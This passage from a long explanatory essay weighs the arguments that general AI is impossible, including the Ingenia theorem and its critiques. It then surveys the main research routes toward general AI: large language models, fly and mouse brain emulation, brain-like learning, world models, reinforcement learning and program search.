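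Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof like the one for the halting problem. He splits premise 4 into the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems and the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but argue for the first, and their wording often shows this, as when they say that "any existing form of mathematics" is inadequate. Two famous physicists may have been wrong about the future of mathematics, and our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

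Rapaport also gives an example of how easily someone can overlook a possibility. Landgrebe and Smith write that there are three types of mathematical logic that a computer can handle. Rapaport names three more, one of which researchers at his and Smith's own university had used in AI for some 40 years.

Even if premise 4 is true, it matters only if an intelligent machine must contain a predictive model of a complex system, and Rapaport doubts that it must. People live among complex systems and get by with crude models of them. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are nowhere near that standard, and Rapaport thinks the sensible comparison is the total number of serious accidents. Errors that grow exponentially are also less serious for a machine that can keep observing its surroundings. A driver predicts the traffic only a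 few seconds ahead and then checks, so her errors have little time to grow.

This reply only partly answers Landgrebe and Smith's worry. They fear a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and such failures can still do harm even if people sometimes make them too. Rapaport accepts that every model leaves something out and that nobody knows how small the gap must be before a system can cope with the real world. But that is a question for experiment, and it gives no reason to think the task is impossible.

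### An argument that depends on a single route

Premise 3 is the weakest. Even if the brain is a complex system and nobody can ever model one, that rules out general AI only if emulating the brain is the only way to build it. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

He distinguishes emulation from simulation to show what else might work. One system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function, by whatever means. It emulates the other only if it also works in the same way, perhaps down to the same algorithm and data structures. Two sorting programs may put any list in the same order by different steps, so each simulates the other without emulating it. General AI needs at most a loose simulation, because human abilities vary and there is no single brain to match. As a colleague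 of Rapaport observed, a machine only has to fall within the human range.

Engineers can also build a system without the kind of model that premise 4 requires. Landgrebe and Smith themselves list steam engines and computers among the systems too complex for complete mathematical analysis, yet engineers build both. Evolution produced the brain without any model, and LLM developers don't model the brain either.

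Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes later in their book, where they go through existing AI projects and argue that each must fail. But a survey of existing methods cannot rule out methods that nobody has tried. One of their verdicts also now looks wrong. They considered it impossible even to begin collecting the data that would let a neural network respond suitably to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond suitably, although he denied that it understood what it said.

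He had a fairly low opinion of LLMs himself, because he thought that they lacked a real ability to reason, remember and revise beliefs, and that developers would have to combine them with programs that represent common sense in explicit symbols. He therefore accepted that Landgrebe and Smith may have shown, at best, that neural networks trained on statistics are not enough by themselves. On that reading, their book argues against only one route to general intelligence, which is a much narrower claim than its title suggests.

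### The cost of learning human behaviour

A newer argument does not assume that anyone has to model the brain. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. They claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

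They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people may display in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the smaller set of behaviours that are human-like in situation *s*. Her program must also fit into a memory of size *K*. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* such that

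Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like, which is 0.25 if 2 of 8 possible behaviours are. The last term is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the margin is one in ten thousand, so in this example a program that behaved like a person 25.01 percent of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia's method for finding such a program may fail on nearly all attempts, provided that its chance of success does not shrink faster than a fraction of the same kind.

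The Ingenia Theorem, as they name it, states that this problem is intractable: no method solves it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference is enormous. With *n* = 100, a method that needs *n*^2 steps takes 10,000 of them. One that needs 2^*n* steps would keep a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second busy for about 40,000 years. (The result relies on the standard but unproved belief that a large class of hard problems has no efficient solution.)

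The proof relies on the difficulty of a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of bits and *y* is a single bit, and must tell which of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Ciphers show why this is hard. If *y* is one bit of an encrypted version of *x*, a short program containing the key predicts it perfectly, but the bits look random to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

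The rest of the proof is a contradiction in four steps:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give *M* the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

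This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so *M* cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" and say that rigorous tests will keep exposing them. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because efficiently building the pieces and joining them would be an efficient way to build the whole. This argument would apply to the groups of narrow agents in the previous section.

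### Is human behaviour an arbitrary puzzle?

Step 2 of the proof gives *M* data that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, identifies this as the central flaw. There is no contradiction if a method learns well from human behaviour but fails on the arbitrary pairs in Hirahara's puzzle, as it might. The proof works only if *M* must succeed on every distribution, which the original paper's appendix does require. But then *M* must be able to learn any function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions cannot be learned efficiently.

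Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images that people see have a hierarchical structure. Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. This leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that no one can efficiently train a program to classify those photographs, although a neural network had learned to do so by 2012.

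The theorem is also about the worst case. A problem is intractable if no efficient method solves all its instances, though many instances may still be easy. Rapaport replies to Landgrebe and Smith that no general method can tell whether a program will stop, but that it is easy to tell for many programs. AI developers only have to learn from one distribution, the one humans produced, so the question is whether that distribution is among the hard ones.

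A defender might try to repair the theorem by arguing that some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher, since people can carry out algorithms whose output nobody can predict without a key. Guerzhoy discusses this repair and finds it unpromising. Human working memory is small, so people carry out long procedures with pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If someone encrypts a message and the key is missing from the data, no program can learn to predict the result, but this failure is hardly interesting, because another person couldn't predict it either.

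Any successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best on all conceivable problems, but a method can suit a particular kind very well. Researchers believe that certain networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits natural images, and children presumably learn human behaviour from relatively few examples for a similar reason. Guerzhoy says that people may never find the right inductive biases for general AI, but that nobody has proved this.

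The theorem is also hard to reconcile with existing systems. LLMs give sensible answers to ordinary questions most of the time, while a random string of letters almost never would, so LLMs perform far above chance. This conflicts with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that present AI fails even the low standard in their formula. They could fairly reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become longer and more complicated, and LLMs may well get worse as situations grow. But the standard also gets easier to meet, because the required margin over chance shrinks, and nothing in the proof shows that a learner must fail on human situations in particular at any length that matters.

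Even a repaired proof would cover only programs that learn to behave like people. A program can perform well without behaving like a person; chess programs, for example, play moves that no person would consider.

### Criteria for emergence inside a network

Krakauer and colleagues argue that nobody has shown LLMs to be intelligent, and that training for ever higher test scores gives little reason to expect intelligence. They do not argue that software could never be intelligent. Their distinction between capability and intelligence, introduced earlier with the calculator example, rests on a demanding idea of what emergence involves.

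The central term is coarse-graining, which means replacing a mass of detail with a few variables that still predict what happens. To follow a liquid molecule by molecule, a physicist would have to record the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. For Krakauer and colleagues, something has emerged only if a shorter description of this kind becomes possible and remains predictive. They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold:

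- **Scaling:** adding more parts brings about a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly into a new state, as in a phase transition.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work better or more efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** it discovers a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it can encode regularities.
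- **Generalisation:** capabilities that arise from one task help to solve others.

A sudden jump in a test score satisfies none of these by itself, regardless of the dispute over metrics, so researchers have to look inside the network.

Krakauer and colleagues have looked for compression in a few cases. One team trained a transformer called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which is the sort of compression Krakauer and colleagues are asking for. But another study described the same internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks, in which a change in the network's performance coincides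 with a reorganisation of its weights, and they accept this as an emergent capability.

On this view, intelligence is the use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems quickly, with little energy, and usually by modifying an idea that worked elsewhere. One example is an experiment in which monkeys and people learned to pair arbitrary symbols, where the correct pairs depended on a hidden context. When either learned by trial and error, the same geometric pattern of activity formed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. But people who received a short verbal explanation formed the pattern within minutes, without long training.

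According to Krakauer and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated this in an LLM. An LLM does respond at once to an instruction in its prompt, so the missing evidence concerns its internal computations. The computations researchers have seen look inelegant. When a team at Anthropic traced a model's computations, it needed an enormous diagram of causes and effects to describe them faithfully, even for fairly simple responses. The diagram's size might partly reflect crude tools, since tracing a mathematician's neurons would not produce a short list of elegant ideas either.

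### The archipelago of experts

Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that rather little human thinking would pass the test of doing more with less. He collects evidence that people are poor at analogy and that experts rely on huge stores of specialised patterns.

The best-known experiment is by Gick and Holyoak (1980), who asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them along different roads. In one version, where the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another, between 35 and 43 percent did. In a further version, the researchers told participants to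 use the story as a hint, and all of them succeeded.

Experts do not seem to escape this. In the studies that Kilov cites:

- surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator, whereas earlier experience with that simulator did;
- radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture;
- chess experts lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces stood at random;
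- the more expert bridge players were, the harder they found it to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules.

Kilov has a similar explanation for scientific breakthroughs, which look like the clearest cases of doing more with less. On one theory of creativity, scientists produce many ideas, can't predict well which are good, and keep the few that work. Someone who makes several great discoveries may just be lucky. Kilov illustrates this with ten thousand people who each toss a coin twenty times, and says that about ten of them will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, so repeated luck is more common than he supposes, but this doesn't show that scientific discovery resembles coin-tossing.

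Kilov argues that if we count people as intelligent despite all this, then to be consistent we must also count an "archipelago of experts" as intelligent. This is an AI made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles and little connection between them. General AI might then arrive as narrow skills gradually accumulate, which he thinks may already be happening in LLMs.

His evidence is a problem for anyone who treats elegant analogy as the mark of intelligence, but less of one for the idea that people have some general ability beyond their store of skills. The surgeon whose skill does not carry over to a new procedure can still learn that procedure, and she can also learn Portuguese or how to run a clinic. Studies of experts measure what people can do with skills they already have, while the example of the verbal explanation is about how quickly they acquire new ones. Gick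 and Holyoak's results fit this too, since people rarely noticed the analogy on their own but a single sentence was enough to get them to use it.

An archipelago with a fixed number of islands would therefore not be generally intelligent as defined here, because it could not handle a task that fell between them. It would qualify if new islands formed readily for new tasks, but Kilov says little about how that would happen. The networks of narrow agents had the same gap, because their router had no agent to send an unfamiliar task to.

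### What a high test score would refute

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well programs handle unfamiliar tasks. A program enters small game-like environments without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment, and a program's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with them.

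Landgrebe and Smith could accept even a perfect score, because each environment follows strict rules and is therefore a logic system. They never denied that computers can handle those. Their argument implies that software will fail in complex surroundings such as traffic or an emergency call. If a program that did not emulate a brain coped with a wide range of such situations as well as people do, premise 3 would be false. Complex systems might still be impossible to model, but that would no longer stop anyone from building general AI.

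A benchmark score could count against the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw about real systems, though it could not refute their theorem. ARC-AGI-3 is not well suited to testing that conclusion, because it rewards solving the game whether or not the program plays as a person would. A better test would draw situations at random from human life and compare a program's behaviour with the range of things people do. Van Rooij and colleagues expect any rigorous comparison to reveal large differences. If careful testers kept finding only small differences, even in long and complicated situations, the most likely explanation would be Guerzhoy's, that human behaviour has enough structure to be learned.

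Krakauer and colleagues would treat a high score as evidence of capability. Counting actions measures one kind of economy, but a program can make few moves and still do a vast amount of computation between them. They would want to know whether the model handles many different games by adapting a few concepts or by using a separate trick for each. A high score is compatible with either, though separate tricks would favour Kilov's picture of how such systems work. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. To find out whether a model adapts concepts or relies on separate tricks, researchers could teach it one game, change a single rule, and measure how much it has to relearn, roughly as the bridge study did with people.

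## The other routes to general AI and how far each has got

Landgrebe and Smith's argument works only if emulating the brain is the only way to build general AI. Researchers are pursuing at least six routes, and most of the money goes to generative AI, which doesn't involve modelling a brain. Investors put $56 billion into it in 2024, according to World Finance's *The race to build a mind*. The European Union's Human Brain Project had about €1 billion to spend over ten years, and it ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

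### Large networks trained on human data

The leading route starts with an LLM, which developers now usually train on images and sound as well as text. They then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This takes trillions of tokens of human writing, a large supply of checkable problems and an enormous amount of computation, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. The resulting models can write code, translate, answer legal questions and operate other software. METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the best of them can also finish long tasks, at least in software. Their competence has gaps, but no other route has yet produced a system with a comparable range.

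### Whole brain emulation

An emulation would copy a mind that already exists, so nobody would have to understand how to design one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work in roughly these steps:

1. **Record.** While the animal is alive, researchers record which neurons fire and when. They also switch some neurons on or off to see how the others respond.
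2. **Map.** After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
3. **Model.** They write equations for the neurons and connections, and use the recordings to set the unknown quantities.
4. **Run.** They connect the model to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

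Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation much as Rapaport does. Their example of a simulation is an LLM trained on a woman's diary. It could imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

The mapping has gone furthest in the fruit fly. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, counts 166,696 neurons of 11,691 types. AI did most of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human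 labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

A connectome is still not a working brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains what it leaves out. The map gives the number of synapses, or contact points, between two neurons. It does not give the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest way round this comes from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who treated all neurons as identical. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

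*w_ij* = *c* × *A_ij*

where *A_ij* is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if they inhibit firing, and *c* is one constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error. If *A_ij* is 20 for one connection and 5 for another, the model makes the first exactly four times as strong.

When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons in this crude model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. So the wiring alone determines a good deal of what a fly's brain does, at least in circuits for simple behaviours such as feeding and grooming.

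In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this kind of model to a virtual body. The model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with food or dust in the virtual world becomes an electrical current in particular sensory neurons, activity spreads through the network, and a handful of output neurons control the body. Two types of neuron steer, one sets the walking speed and another extends the mouthparts. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the company's video, in which the fly walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

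At the time of the announcement, Eon had published the code for the brain model, which was already two years old, but not for the link between brain and body. That link needs scrutiny because if only a few signals leave the brain and separate software turns them into leg movements, much of the skill at walking may be in that software.

Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, built a deliberately absurd example of this problem. They attached the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly. They fed the fly's sensory signals into the worm's network and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a real fly. The researchers point out that nobody could learn anything about worms or flies from this, because the trained network had made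 up for the wrong brain.

Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence of a faithful emulation. Mineault finds the same weakness in most of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026. One seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator admitted that he had overtrained it on a single track and that it could not play others. A better test would compare the model's internal activity with recordings that were not used to build it, or silence the same neurons in the model and in a living fly and check whether both change in the same way.

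Mouse brains, with about 70 million neurons, are far harder. The largest piece densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025) reports a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex, run on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the model's builders had to infer much of the wiring because they lacked a complete connectome. In March 2026, Eon said it planned to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

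The cost of mapping is falling quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and the whole project would take up to 17 years. He now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. The savings would come from swelling brain tissue until its connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, using protein labels to give each neuron its own colour, and tracing neurons with better software. That would be about $1.40 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion.

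Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes about 10^14 FLOPS and one to two terabytes of memory. One modern AI chip is fast enough but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven chips. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each needed as much computation and memory as a mouse neuron, simulating the whole brain would take up to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. A large AI data centre has that many, though sending data between them could slow the simulation.

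The scarcest data are recordings of neural activity. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and in mice the limit is about a million neurons, just over 1 percent. Researchers can scan dead tissue for as long as they like, but they can record from a living brain for only minutes or hours. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore treats scanning and functionalization, the step from a map to a working model, as separate problems. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn in small animals how structure determines function and then apply the rule to larger brains, but nobody has found such a rule yet.

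Researchers also disagree on how much detail an emulation needs. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that emulation is unlikely without tiny probes that can monitor synapses in a living brain, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. The probes may be unnecessary if simple electrical models are enough. Schons expects the first human emulation within decades, not years.

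A finished emulation of a human brain would need no LLM and would be generally intelligent almost by definition, since the brain it copies is. But a perfect emulation of a fly's brain would have only a fly's abilities, so this route could make steady progress for a long time without producing anything that resembles general AI.

### Brain-like learning algorithms

An engineer might copy how the brain learns without copying the contents of any particular brain. Eth calls the result neuromorphic AI and notes that it needs more understanding than emulation does but less detail. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects general AI to come this way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that LLMs lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that somebody will eventually find.

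His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks it is one learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times with small variations, that starts with random connections and learns from experience. The brain's whole design has to fit into the genome, so it can't be very complicated. The design also changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet humans used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, without evolving a new version for each task.

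Byrnes thinks that most forecasts about AI overlook how much work a brain-like algorithm would save. Today, engineers have to adapt an AI system before a company can use it for industrial design. Byrnes expects this step to become unnecessary, whereas many people expect future AIs to do it. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, and he thinks that a brain-like AI would do the same.

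This route would mean working out what the cortex computes, writing it as a program, and letting the program learn from experience, starting from random settings. Researchers are still on the first step. Byrnes says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are toys with no practical use. This route has no result to compare with an LLM, or even with the fly.

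He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that LLMs used in 2022. PaLM, a large model of that year, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21. A gaming chip that performs 10^14 operations per second would need about ten months. The same total spread over the first twenty years of a human life is 4 × 10^12 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of what Zanichelli and colleagues allow for running a mouse brain. His guess could be right if most of what neurons do is biological housekeeping that a program can skip, but nobody can check it without knowing the algorithm.

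Byrnes also answers the objection that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people could have thought of some ideas much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Mathematicians have also failed for generations to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof might still turn out to be short. Once a brain-like system does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He guesses that general AI is "probably 5–25 years" away.

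The cortex is proof that a learning algorithm of this kind exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. Its compact design is no argument against LLMs, because the program that trains an LLM is short too. The stronger contrast is that a child becomes fluent after hearing a tiny fraction of the words in an LLM's training data. Byrnes asserts that LLMs will never carry out projects such as founding and growing a billion-dollar company on their own, but he explicitly declines to argue for it in this essay.

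In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) gives a more cautious reason to study brains. Spending on computation cannot keep growing at its recent rate once a single computer cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If LLMs have not reached general intelligence by then, further progress will depend on new ideas, and the brain is a natural place to look for them. He recommends studying whole brains because much of their ability may come from parts that use different methods working together.

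The fly may be a poor guide here. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the map, hopes the fly's efficient wiring will suggest better designs for artificial systems. But Mineault notes that wiring determines most of what a fly does, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning, which is what Byrnes is looking for.

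### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of an agent's actions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that AI should learn such models mainly by watching the world, and use them to plan. He doesn't expect LLMs to reach human-level intelligence.

Part of LeCun's case is that text alone provides too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes per second, that makes 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who have been blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else.

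LeCun has also argued that errors in an LLM's output must pile up, using the same arithmetic as the exact-match calculation. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37 percent of the time, and one of 20,000 tokens does so about twice in a billion attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that errors are permanent. Reasoning models now write out very long chains of working and still reach correct answers, partly because they can notice a mistake and go back.

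His alternative avoids predicting every detail. In the version that Meta published in 2025 as V-JEPA 2, the process runs as follows:

1. An encoder network turns a video clip into a list of numbers that summarises its content.
2. The training program hides part of the clip. A predictor network tries to predict the summary of the hidden part from the rest, so it can ignore things like the exact flutter of leaves.
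3. Another network learns how the summary changes when a robot arm moves in a particular way.
4. To act, the robot gets a picture of the goal. The program tries out many sequences of movements in its model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement and plans again.

In step 2, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same summary. The designers prevent this by taking the target summaries from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

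V-JEPA 2, a model with about a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. Mido Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and a box in 65 percent. Planning each action took about 16 seconds on one gaming chip. The planning didn't use an LLM, though the team connected the model's encoder to one for answering questions about videos.

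This is a real result in robotics, achieved with very little robot experience (62 hours). But people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the plans covered only short movements. LeCun proposes to handle longer plans with a hierarchy of models, in which the upper levels predict further ahead in less detail. No one has yet shown that a system built this way could plan a week's work, or reason about things a camera can't record, such as the obligations in a contract.

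### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think useful human data is running out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an agent that learns only from people will struggle to discover what people don't know. They think future agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards that come from the world instead of a human judge.

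Their best precedent is AlphaZero, which Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind built in 2017. It started with only the rules of a game and a network with random weights. The program played against itself, using the network to suggest moves and a search to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves chosen by the search and to predict the results of the games, which made the next round of search stronger. After nine hours of training and 44 million games of chess, it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, with the rest drawn. It needed no human games and no LLM, but generating the training games alone took 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips.

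Chess suits learning by trial and error unusually well, because the rules are known exactly, a computer can play thousands of games at once, and nobody disputes who won. At an hour per game, one player would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games without a break. A program learning surgery or diplomacy this way could not practise so fast, and some of its errors would do serious harm.

DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, needs less practice because it learns a world model and rehearses inside it. With the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks, each on a single chip. In Minecraft, it learned to collect diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without seeing a person play. But it trained a new network for each task, so each trained agent was narrow even though the learning method was general.

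Silver and Sutton propose that agents could get richer rewards from measurements. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter might learn from her heart rate, sleep and steps. Her reports of satisfaction would correct the mixture of signals if it rewarded the wrong thing. The design is plausible, but they do not report a system that has become broadly competent this way.

One of their main examples also begins with human data. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started from a pretrained language model and about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then produced some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. With a second program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. So learning from experience has added a great deal to what a language model learned from people, and it has produced superhuman skill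 from scratch in closed games, but it has not yet produced general competence from scratch.

### Program search and very small networks

Some researchers build systems that infer a rule from a few examples instead of training on a vast number. Their usual test is ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

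A program search looks for code that turns every example input into the right output. A person writes a set of basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area". The computer tries combinations of them until one works on all the examples, then runs it on the new grid. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles this way, without an LLM. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 100 operations give 10^10 sequences of five steps and 10^20 sequences of ten.

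An LLM can narrow the search by suggesting likely programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and solved half of a public test set. This method works much better than blind search, but, as in AlphaEvolve, the LLM supplies most of the knowledge.

The Tiny Recursive Model uses no LLM. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described it in *Less is More* (2025), which tests how far a very small network can get by repeatedly revising its own answer. The network has two layers and 7 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. It works with the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes.

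1. It updates the notes six times, looking at the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes.
2. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
3. It goes through both steps three times, which has roughly the effect of a network with 42 layers.
4. In training, it repeats this whole process up to 16 times per puzzle, and the training program corrects it after each round.

The model solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set, and 8 percent in the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than many LLMs at the time. Training took about three days on four high-end chips, which could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP in that time. That is about 1/500,000 of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

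The result shows that some reasoning puzzles need far less computation than LLMs spend on them, but not that a tiny network can be general. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for ARC, Sudoku and mazes. The ARC network also trained on the example pairs of the test puzzles, in many rotated and recoloured versions, so it cannot simply be given a new kind of puzzle and solve it. LLM-based systems have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, using much more computation. Seven million parameters are also too few to store what a general system has to know about law or chemistry, though a small reasoning network might one day look up such knowledge elsewhere.

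### What researchers believe about current methods

Many AI researchers doubted in 2025 that the leading route would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 percent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

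The question behind the 76 percent figure was about scaling up all current AI approaches, though people often quote the result as a verdict on LLMs. A respondent could therefore have answered "unlikely" while expecting LLMs to reach general intelligence with better memory or a new training method. The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67 percent worked in universities and 53 percent in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Participants could choose which topics to answer, so the 76 percent may come from a much smaller group. Only 31 percent, or about 147 people, answered the questions on AI with physical bodies, and 35 percent of them thought artificial evolution a promising way to build such AI.

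Byrnes guesses that over 95 percent of people who work on AI safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, a view he disagrees with. Even if his figure is only roughly right, the majority view in that group is very different from the majority view in other groups, which suggests that people's views depend heavily on where they work.

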